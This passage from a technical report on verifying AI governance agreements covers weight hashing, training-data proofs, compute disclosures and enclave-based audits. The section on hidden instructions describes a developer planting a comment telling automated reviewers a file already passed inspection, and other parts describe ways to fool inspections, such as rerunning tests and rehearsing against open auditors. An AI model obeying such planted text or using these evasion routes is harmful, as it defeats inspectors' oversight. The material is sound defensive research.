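Scher and Thiergart suggest authenticating a model by checking that the code and weights in the enclave during the evaluation are the same as in deployment or training. The hashes of the last training checkpoint, the file under test and the file on the machines that serve customers must all match. If all three stages run in enclaves, each enclave can sign the hash of the weights it loaded.

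This link may be one of the easier parts of verification to build. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running seems both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Customers have reason to want this proof because, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out, a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, and users can't reliably tell from the answers. Anthropic proposes that the provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that each response came from it.

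Companies often serve a different file from the one that came out of training. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, which would shrink the example model from two terabytes to about half a terabyte. The quantized model may behave almost as before, but its hash is completely different, and comparing hashes can't show that the two files are related. To link them, an enclave can run the conversion as another check. It loads the committed weights, quantizes them by an agreed method, and signs the hashes of both files. This works because a fixed rounding program gives the same output every time.

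The signed conversion proves where the quantized file came from but not that it would get the same test score. If the full-precision model scores close to the limit, a small change in behaviour could put the quantized model on the other side of it. A developer might also deliberately train a model whose behaviour changes after rounding. Testing the version that customers use is safer.

Fine-tuning also breaks the link, and with better reason, because it can change what the model can do. A chain of signed statements, such as Laminator produces, can show that the new weights came from the tested ones through a particular procedure on particular data, but not that the new model is still under the limit. So either the inspector has to test again after each update, or the rule has to define which updates are too small to matter.

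Engineers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the base model. The adapter changes the answers but leaves the base model's file untouched, so the file's hash still matches. The commitment therefore has to cover everything that shapes an answer, including adapters, hidden instructions, connected tools and the code that selects each token.

### From the data to the weights

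Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not which data produced them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposed a public trust for training data, described how a developer could cheat by training a model first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. A record that began at the second stage would be accurate but would omit the scraped data.

To rule this out, the inspector needs a training transcript, which records the whole run, including the code and settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and a series of checkpoints. The idea comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving ownership of a model. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the data recorded between them, and compares the result with the later one.

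*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for governments based on such transcripts. At random moments, each AI chip's firmware would save the part of the model held in the chip's memory and log a hash of it. The developer would submit hashed transcripts that accounted for these snapshots, and inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips. The developer and inspectors would then check the transcripts on a cluster they both trusted, so the inspectors would never see the raw data.

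Shavit calculated that at a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, they would need about 24,300, because fewer of the company's chips would have taken part. These figures assume that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit expected the transcript tests to remain rules of thumb for some time, and suggested that inspectors keep some of them secret so that the developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing every test they would run on it.

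Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed such tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They defined a Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a set of weights. The protocol should accept honest training transcripts and, with high probability, reject any that name different data, even if the developer uses more computing power for the forgery than for the original training, which a state might well do. Choi and colleagues did not claim to have a provably secure protocol.

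Without further rules, a transcript is easy to forge. The developer could declare that training started from weights that were already finished, or construct data that pushes the weights in whatever direction it likes. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data:

seed = H( H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand )

d_1 to d_a are the training records, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which allows several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one record gives a completely different order, which no longer fits the recorded checkpoints. The inspector can recompute the seed from the hashes alone. But because the hashes are unsalted, the inspector could also use them to test guesses about individual records, so a confidential version would need salts.

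A cheaper test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization for a record d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

On average, the value is highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d, and then falls. The inspector can test 1% of the records from each segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints, to see whether the value peaks at the expected checkpoint. This test and the seed check together use 1.3% of the original training compute. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the test detected checkpoints forged by averaging real ones and a transcript spliced together from two different runs.

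The test can't detect extra data that the developer leaves out of the transcript, because the inspector doesn't know which records to try. The banned protocols pose this problem. Choi and colleagues simulated it by choosing one of 18 segments and adding either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorization test didn't detect either addition, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it on the declared data produced different final weights.

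They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and that the method can't yet find copyright violations or hidden backdoors. The method would probably miss 100,000 virus protocols of 5,000 tokens each, which come to half a billion tokens, or about 0.003% of the 15 trillion in the running example. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, a stage that has become much more important since 2023, because nobody knows the data in advance.

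The protocol offered no secrecy either, because it assumed the developer could trust the inspector with its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggested that the developer might hand over only hashes and supply the matching files on a secure cluster during the check, but they left this to future work.

### Replaying a segment on another machine

Even an honest rerun of the training doesn't produce exactly the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so the sum of several numbers depends on the order in which they are added. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the differences grow over many training steps.

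An inspector therefore can't just compare hashes after a rerun. It has to measure how far the new checkpoint Ŵ_i is from the recorded one W_i, relative to how far training moved the weights from their common starting point W_(i−1):

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½ ( ‖Ŵ_i − W_(i−1)‖ + ‖W_i − W_(i−1)‖ )

If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both runs and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The inspector accepts any error below a tolerance ε, which it can set by repeating an honest run several times. The inspector will accuse honest developers if ε is too small and may accept a forgery if ε is too large.

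In the AFTUNE experiments, the tolerance was too small to hide a harmful behaviour planted during training. But Jin, Zhang and colleagues replayed only a few steps at a time, so rounding errors had less time to build up than in the 1,000-step segments of the GPT-2 experiments. The result also covers only the attacks they tried. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list as still open the related problem of recognising code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

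Replays also require a lot of computation for the largest models. Rerunning 1% of the example model's training takes 9 × 10^23 operations. On the chip assumed earlier, this is 625,000 chip-hours, or 26 days on 1,000 chips. The inspector also has to trust the machines that run the replay.

### How many records to open

Since the inspector can't rerun everything or read every document, it has to rely on samples. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

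P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false (f = 1%) and the inspector opens 300 of them (n = 300), the chance of finding at least one false record is P = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. When the dataset is large, its total size hardly matters, so 300 openings work about as well for ten billion records as for a million. But 95% confidence takes about 3/f openings, so the required sample grows quickly as false records become rarer. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 openings give a 26% chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

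The formula assumes that the developer committed to all the records before the inspector drew the sample, and that the inspector recognises every false record in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the effective f falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detecting at least one false record in 300 openings drops from 95% to 78%.

Sampling fails when a single false record is enough to break the rule. If one banned document is hidden among ten billion, opening 300 at random gives about a three in 100 million chance of finding it. If a developer cheats in only one of 1,000 training segments, rerunning ten at random gives a 1% chance of including that segment.

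The inspector doesn't need to sample when searching for documents, because the search program in the enclave can read every record. Samples are needed mainly for work that takes a lot of compute or labour, such as replaying training or having a person read documents to check a classifier's labels. Even a complete search will not find a banned document that the developer left out of the committed dataset.

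### Work that nobody declared

No check on declared work can rule out undeclared work. A developer can submit a perfect transcript of one model while training another elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

Inspectors looking for hidden data centres have to start with the chips. Shavit noted that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at the level used for efficient AI training. He proposed recording each chip's owner from the factory onward and using random inspections to confirm that the owner still has it. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on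 how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

In known data centres, inspectors can compare declared work with physical signals. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record the current drawn by a GPU for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model only to data from permitted activity (idling and answering requests), so it needed no examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with declared work, the model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

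It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on them. The monitor also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, in which network taps hash all data entering or leaving a data centre so that an auditor can demand the originals later.

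*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes a system to account for all of a company's computing capacity. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development needs such a system, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. He applies this argument to rules that only require safeguards as well, since a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden machines.

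Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such disclosures would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time and the user. For research jobs it also records the code and datasets, and for jobs that run a finished model, the model and the number of tokens.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, and sorts the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't, using both AI classifiers and people. It also estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
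3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. Safeguard classifiers and other research use 4% each, and the remaining 2% goes to serving customer traffic that later feeds into training. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish such figures where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that companies must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

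The company draws the sample of 30 projects in proportion to their computing power. The sample has a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project that accounts for 10% of the non-capabilities work, but only a 26% chance if the project accounts for 1%. If the project is included, someone still has to recognise from its description that the label is wrong.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. Their diagram marks seven attacks, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published figures. They are especially worried about external compute, meaning work done on computers outside the company's own accounts, and about capabilities research labelled as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie, as staff learn to phrase their work to suit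 the rules. They also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. Another weak spot is that their logging scheme keeps no transcripts of jobs covered by a promise to retain no customer data.

Mislabelling is hard to prevent because so much research serves more than one purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary of capabilities research too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Counting all of a company's work would be simplest, but it would discourage the company from using its remaining chips for safety research or for serving customers. They also propose ignoring activities that use little computing power.

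Dean and Larsen estimate that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they stress that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, it may be acceptable for a rule about shares, such as a cap on capabilities research, but it is much too large for a ban on a specific training run. For the company with 100,000 chips in the earlier example, 6% of a year's capacity is about 53 million chip-hours, enough for 7.6 × 10^25 operations. That is close to the 9 × 10^25 used to train the example model.

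Training the finished model on the banned dataset, half a billion tokens of virus protocols, would take far less computation. It would require about 3 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 2,100 chip-hours. The company could do this on 100 chips in less than a day, using about 0.0002% of its yearly capacity.

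## Running a jointly approved check in an attested enclave

Once the developer has committed to its files, the two sides can test them in an enclave without revealing their inputs to each other. Suppose the inspector in the running example wants to ask the trillion-parameter model 500 secret questions. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a set-up for such tests. According to Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts software in enclaves, the auditor supplies the test data and the code to run the test, the developer supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results.

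Attestation is only one part of such a run. From start to finish, it goes like this:

1. Both sides agree on a plan and sign it. The plan fixes the program, the hashes of the model and the test, the form of the result and the number of runs. The enclave's software refuses any plan that lacks a signature. The inspector therefore can't replace a capability test with a program that copies out the weights, and the developer can't replace it with an easier test.
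2. The enclave boots and issues its attestation report, which includes a fresh public key. The machine's owner can no longer run different software without the inspector noticing.
3. Each side rebuilds the software from source code and compares the measurement it gets with the one in the report. Without this step, the two sides might read and approve one program and then run another.
4. Each side encrypts its input for this enclave alone. It picks a random key, encrypts the file with it, and then encrypts the random key with the enclave's public key. The developer's network carries the inspector's questions, but the developer can't read them.
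5. The enclave decrypts the files in its protected memory, hashes them there and compares the hashes with the plan. If it hashed them on disk and loaded them afterwards, the machine's owner could swap a file in between.
6. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area with no network connection and no access to the rest of the enclave. Malicious code hidden in the test or the model then can't send secrets out or alter the hashes.
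7. The enclave signs the result together with the hashes and the inspector's nonce, releases it and shuts down. The signature prevents anyone from editing the result or attaching it to another model. Wiping the memory keeps one run's secrets out of the next.

TikTok has released open-source software that works in much the same way. It signs each evaluation result along with hashes of the model and the evaluation script (Sun and Choi, *ManaTEE*).

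A run can go wrong even if the hardware works. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an incomplete measurement as perhaps the most likely failure. If the measurement leaves out a start-up option that switches off the scoring code, the developer can use that option and still present the expected hash. An audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps. Software can also change after the chip has measured it, so the image should contain no remote login, package manager or other tool that could alter it.

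The program also needs to hash the model carefully. Suppose that, to hide the order of the layers, it hashes each layer separately and sorts the hashes before combining them. The developer could then rearrange the layers into a different model with the same final hash, without breaking the hash function.

### Rebuilding the program from source

Compiling the same source code twice often produces two slightly different programs. The compiler may write the date into the file, or the build may download the newest version of a library. Any difference changes the measurement completely, and the inspector can't tell from the hash whether the cause is a date or a back door. To make a build reproducible, the programmers have to specify the compiler, the libraries and every other input by hash, and remove anything that depends on the time or the machine.

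Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments and found that 91% were not reproducible. In 80% of cases the operator did not provide both the source code and a reference build to compare with. The tools are part of the problem. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), Amazon's standard process for building enclave images is generally not reproducible, although specifying the dependencies by hash and using a suitable toolchain fixes this. The parties to an inspection can insist on a reproducible build, but ordinary commercial software may not come with one.

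An attested build avoids the repeat compilation by compiling the program once, inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the finished program. *Kettle* (2026) notes that this takes less work than rebuilding but shifts trust to the enclave's hardware. The inspector also needs a reason to trust the software that did the compiling. *Kettle* makes that software's image reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it and add its measurement to a list of approved ones. An inspector who already relies on the same make of chip for the run takes on little extra risk by relying on it for the build too. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses attested builds to keep the source code secret.

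### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, contains the most complete published design for such a run. It describes three protocols, for preparing a model, testing it and serving it to users. All three publish their attestations in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't alter unnoticed. The log also holds the hashes of the audited files, and the enclave's software is public, so outsiders can rebuild the environment in which a test took place.

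The preparation protocol is for models too large for the test enclave. It performs the signed conversion that links a quantized model to the original, and returns the smaller version to the developer encrypted.

For the audit, a new enclave boots with a new key. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a single overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The published pseudocode mistakenly passes only the two hashes to the signing function. A real implementation must also sign the result, as the paper's text describes, or the machine's owner could attach a different score to a valid signature.

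The third protocol covers everyday use. Before it accepts a model, the serving enclave downloads the audit attestations from the log and includes them in its own attestation. It then loads the developer's model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. For each answer, it signs a statement covering the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer can show that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car was the audited one.

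They tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which ran only on CPUs and had limited memory, so they quantized the model to four bits per weight. They used 500 prompts each from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the quantized model on two machines without an enclave, and a full-precision version on a GPU.

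| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but that is based on the plain CPU's price of $2.61. Little of the gap comes from the enclave's protections, since with four cores it ran only 10% slower than the plain machine. The enclave cost roughly twice as much as the plain CPU because it needed a larger rented machine and could use only half of that machine's cores. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model on a CPU instead of a GPU.

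Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the quantization and a smaller context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once), so the enclave didn't cause it either. The lower accuracy would still matter in an inspection, because if a rule capped MMLU accuracy at 55%, the quantized model would pass while the full-precision model would fail.

The design requires everyone to trust the maker of the enclave, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also creates more places where the secrets could leak, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the weights and the questions.

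### What enclaves cost on GPUs

GPU enclaves have removed most of the slowdown. In the 2026 trial that Trask and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave with Nvidia's H100 chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured the slowdown on a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. With the protection switched off, a seven-billion-parameter model produced 17.7% more tokens per second, and a 30-billion-parameter model produced 21.1% more. Secure Boot, which checks the software at start-up, was disabled on their machine, so they do not claim that the configuration was fully secure.

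Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reduced the performance loss to between 1% and 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, even with a 229-billion-parameter model spread over eight of them. With unmodified software, the loss was 30% to 40%. The protection slows communication but hardly affects calculation. Each command from the main processor to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel, which takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long, but only 4% longer when the program bundled the commands into one. Training on eight GPUs had a performance loss of 10% to 13%, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

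For the running example, memory is a tighter limit than speed. Eight B200s together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, and the trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. The model would fit at one byte per weight instead of two, but the inspector would then be testing a quantized version. It could instead be spread over several machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this, and expect the protection to make it harder.

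### A language model as the auditor

In all these runs, the check is ordinary code. Code can score answers and count documents, but it can't easily judge whether a training script does what the developer promised in its safety policy, or whether the work recorded in a research log is on a banned topic. A human expert can judge these things but will remember what they read. A language model in an enclave could read the material, answer the question and lose everything it has read when the enclave shuts down.

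Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Several parties with private data x_1 to x_n want to compute

y = F(x_1, …, x_n)

where F may be a question in plain language that nobody could write as a formula. The arrangement has to meet three conditions:

- The model keeps nothing from one use to the next. In early 2025, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee this, so operators had to isolate them and switch them off and on again between uses.
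- The environment controls what goes in and what comes out, and the parties can verify that it uses the right model, the right prompt and the agreed limits.
- The model is competent at the task, and all parties trust it.

In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely. The two sides agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the business's code and the description of its database. The only answers that can leave the environment are YES and NO.

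Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proof. Nobody can prove that a model will interpret a loosely worded question correctly. They also showed that a language model can be poorly suited to a precise task. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, a thousand small networks and asked for each whether a proposed colouring gave any two connected points the same colour. Its accuracy was 35%, mostly because it rejected correct colourings. It did better when asked to write code to check them. Current models are far more capable, but code is still the better choice for precise checks because it takes little computation and can't be persuaded to give a wrong answer.

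*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working version built with an Intel enclave and an H100 GPU. The enclave signs separate statements about the model's weights, the private inputs and each answer, so a regulator can check which model and data produced each answer. A second language model reads every answer before release and rewrites any that would reveal protected details.

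*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, also from 2026, describes an "auditor in a box" for two parties that distrust each other. Both parties sign a plan, and an open-source language model in an enclave carries it out. The enclave evaluates only questions in the plan, and any change to the plan needs new signatures from both parties.

The main application is monitoring chats. AI companies want to search customers' conversations for misuse, but some customers insist that the company keep no data. In the published demonstration, each step of the plan is a piece of Python code or a prompt for a particular open model. The first step compares the company's question with its published monitoring policy and stops the run if the question goes beyond that policy. The next step runs the question on the encrypted chats. The last steps remove personal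 details and check the output against the policy before the company sees anything.

An inspector could use the same box. With access to the developer's systems, the inspector would first find out which records matter and then write a test of them, such as whether the developer trains on its models' private reasoning. The box could run the test every week without the inspector present. But the inspector would have to return periodically to confirm that the box still receives the real records, since it can't detect whether logs have been left out.

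The design assumes that the enclave is secure and that the language model is reliable. The model has to be competent, and it is open so that both sides can examine it. Even a competent model can't work out how a company divides its computing power if the records leave out how the scheduling system works. The design also assumes that each side might cheat but doesn't want to get caught. That may be true of a company under contract, but it is less certain for a state that expects to gain a decisive lead.

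Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, offers some evidence on reliability. He built a language-model auditor for an enclave that could list, read and search private code files. Another model, working for the inspector, turned a broad question into narrow ones, which the auditor could answer only with true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, and an audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

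When Rowstron gave the inspector's model the wrong paper, the system correctly reported in all 21 cases that the code didn't implement it. With the right papers, it gave a few unexpected answers about whether the code matched the paper and supported its results, but these seemed correct when he checked them by hand. Its more subjective judgements, about whether the code was complete, of production quality and cryptographically correct, were less stable. These questions have little to do with the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when he swapped the papers, so a developer near the borderline could pass or fail by chance. Rowstron emulated the enclave and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so the experiment tested the auditor's judgement but not its secrecy.

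### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Unlike ordinary scoring code, a language-model auditor is vulnerable to prompt injection. The developer writes the documents that the auditor reads and can hide instructions in them. For example, the developer might add a comment to a training script telling automated reviewers that the file has already passed inspection. If the injection works, the enclave will put a valid signature on a wrong answer.

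An open model makes the attack easier to prepare because, as Shumailov and colleagues note, attackers can use a copy to develop their tricks offline. The developer can try thousands of hidden instructions on its own machines and bring only the one that works to the inspection. The inspector can also examine the model because it is open.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes cleaning the documents first. The system is for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications, where applicants have the same motive to cheat. It removes invisible text, hidden comments and control characters, and flags phrases that look like instructions to the evaluator. A report of anything suspicious accompanies the signed record, which contains hashes of the original and cleaned documents. The cleaning runs outside the enclave,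 on the agency's machines. If the developer hosts the inspection, the cleaning has to move inside the enclave, or the developer could tamper with it. Cleaning will also miss instructions that look like ordinary text, such as a comment that describes a forbidden procedure as harmless, which may be a trick or an honest opinion.

Rowstron relies on deterrence instead. Before the audit, the developer commits to every file. The auditor and the developer's system then keep a running hash of everything that passes between them:

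H_i = H(H_(i−1) ‖ q_i ‖ a_i)

where q_i is the auditor's request and a_i is the reply. The developer has to sign the final hash to obtain a result. A hidden instruction can influence the auditor only if the auditor reads it, and once it has, the instruction is part of a record that the developer has signed.

This may deter a company that answers to a court. But the detailed log is encrypted with the developer's key, so the inspector can't read it unless the developer agrees or a judge orders the developer to decrypt it. If the inspector were a rival state, it would have a signed hash of evidence it has no way to see. Rowstron accepts that an injection may succeed and produce a clean audit, and argues that legal or contractual remedies can address this later.

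Keeping the auditor's weights secret from the developer would prevent rehearsals, but the developer would then have to trust a model it can't examine. That model could be built to leak information, for instance by raising a false alarm whenever it detects a certain training technique. The two sides could reduce this risk by using five models from different countries and releasing only the majority's answer, because three of the five would then have to be rigged to send the same signal. They can also limit the answer to a single bit and allow the developer to appeal against a false alarm. The plan can also leave as little as possible to the language model, for example by having code do all the counting and comparing.

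### Aborted and repeated runs

A developer that hosts the machine can spoil a run without breaking the enclave, by shutting the machine down or restarting the run. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks they consider, and their published protocols omit protection against replays, so an actual inspection needs further rules.

Repeating a test is useful to a cheat because scores vary by chance. In the Cambridge experiment, the same quantized model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three set-ups. If the limit had been 50%, it would have failed twice and passed once. A fixed random seed may not solve this, since the team's settings list the same seed for every task. Suppose a model over the limit has a 5% chance of a passing score in any one run. A developer that runs the test n times and shows only the best result passes with probability

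P = 1 − 0.95^n

That is 51% after 14 runs and 90% after 45. The enclave can't prevent this by itself. It keeps no data after it shuts down, which protects the secrets but also means it can't count its runs.

The remedy is to record every start in a log outside the developer's control. In the Cambridge design, the enclave publishes an attestation to a transparency log as soon as it boots, before either side sends its input. An inspector who sees 45 starts and one result will suspect that the developer reran the check and reported only a favorable result. The enclave should wait for a signed receipt from the log before accepting any input, because otherwise the developer could block the attestation on its own network.

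Keeping the test questions secret gives extra protection against repeated runs. Each boot creates a new key pair, so questions encrypted for one run can't be decrypted in the next, and the developer has to ask the inspector for a new copy. The log is essential for checks that need no secret from the inspector, such as counting banned documents in the developer's own data, because the developer can supply all the inputs and repeat the run at will.

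The developer gains most from switching off the machine if it already knows that the result is bad. The enclave should therefore encrypt the result for the inspector, or publish it in the log, before the developer can read it. Pass and fail messages should have the same length and be sent at a fixed time, since a run that ends early might reveal the outcome. Rowstron suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, if timing is a concern. A developer that can't see the result gains nothing by stopping a run at random, because the next run has the same 5% chance of passing.

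A developer that is certain to fail loses nothing by stopping the run, so the plan must set a deadline and count a missing result as a fail. To be fair to honest developers, it should also allow a few retries. If 2% of runs crash for innocent reasons, and the crashes are independent, the chance of three crashes in a row is eight in a million.

The rule also lets the inspector cheat by withholding its key or submitting test code that crashes, which would make the developer fail without having done anything wrong. The enclave can log each stage of the run, such as the arrival of each input and the start of the test, to help settle who is at fault. The two sides can also try the test code on a public model beforehand, using dummy questions.

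A log of starts doesn't record rehearsals outside the enclave. With an open-weight auditor, the developer can rehearse the whole audit on its own machines, guessing the likely questions and editing its documents until the auditor's answers are favorable. The inspector can make this harder by demanding commitments to the documents before it announces the audit, and by choosing its questions afterwards.

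## Keeping the test and the code secret too: the 2026 Gemini trial

Joint approval depends on both sides being able to read the program before they sign the plan, but some of the code is secret too. A developer's inference code, which turns a prompt and the weights into an answer, reveals how the model's layers are arranged and which shortcuts make it run efficiently. The evaluator also wants to hide its scoring code. But if each side hides its code, neither can tell whether the other's program will copy secrets out of the enclave.

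Trask and colleagues propose a solution in *Double Blind Evals*, released on August 27, 2026, along with a report on its first use with a company's secret model.

### Code with parts blacked out

Programs consist of functions, which consist of smaller functions. The most basic operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, are public. The secret is how the developer combines them. If none of the basic operations can send data out of the enclave, a combination of them can't either. Each side can therefore black out its secret lines, as long as a tool that both sides trust confirms that the hidden lines call only functions on an allow-list. The functions on this list neither open a network connection nor write anywhere data could leave from.

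Suppose the developer in the running example has found a better way to decide how strongly each number passes from one layer to the next. The trick is a factor of 1.7 in the third line of this function, which uses the open-source library PyTorch:

```
def layer(x, W, b):
    h = torch.matmul(x, W)
    h = torch.mul(h, torch.sigmoid(1.7 * h))
    return torch.add(h, b)
```

The evaluator receives this version:

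```
def layer(x, W, b):
    h = torch.matmul(x, W)
    h = ████████████████████████████████
    return torch.add(h, b)
```

It comes with a signed statement confirming that the hidden line calls only functions on the allow-list. The evaluator can see that some calculation happens there, but not which one. The evaluator's questions enter the function in numerical form as x, and the evaluator relies on the statement for assurance that they go no further than the function's result. If the developer had hidden a line such as upload(x), the check would have failed, because upload isn't on the list.

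OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with data its owners won't share, makes the two programs that do this. PySyft takes in each side's code and files and runs the code only after both sides approve it. The other, syft-restrict, checks the blacked-out parts of the code when a side submits it. An evaluator can black out parts of its scoring code too.

Secrecy makes the test program hard to write because the evaluator can't see the model it will run on. PySyft therefore lets each side upload a mock, a fake version of its model or test that the other side can download. A mock model might accept a prompt and return random words in the right format, and a mock test might contain five invented questions. The evaluator debugs the program on the mock model and then submits it to run on the real one. If the model has a standard interface, as most chat models do, the developer can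 name that interface instead of uploading a mock.

OpenMined used a similar method before it worked with enclaves. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how OpenMined installed software with synthetic data at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Four outside researchers used the software to study recommender systems in a project that ended in November 2023.

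A mock model can reveal secrets. If its layers are as wide as the real model's, the evaluator can learn the real width from it. A test that only sends text doesn't need the width, but a test that trains a classifier on the model's activations does, because the width determines how many numbers the classifier takes as input.

### What an allow-list lets through

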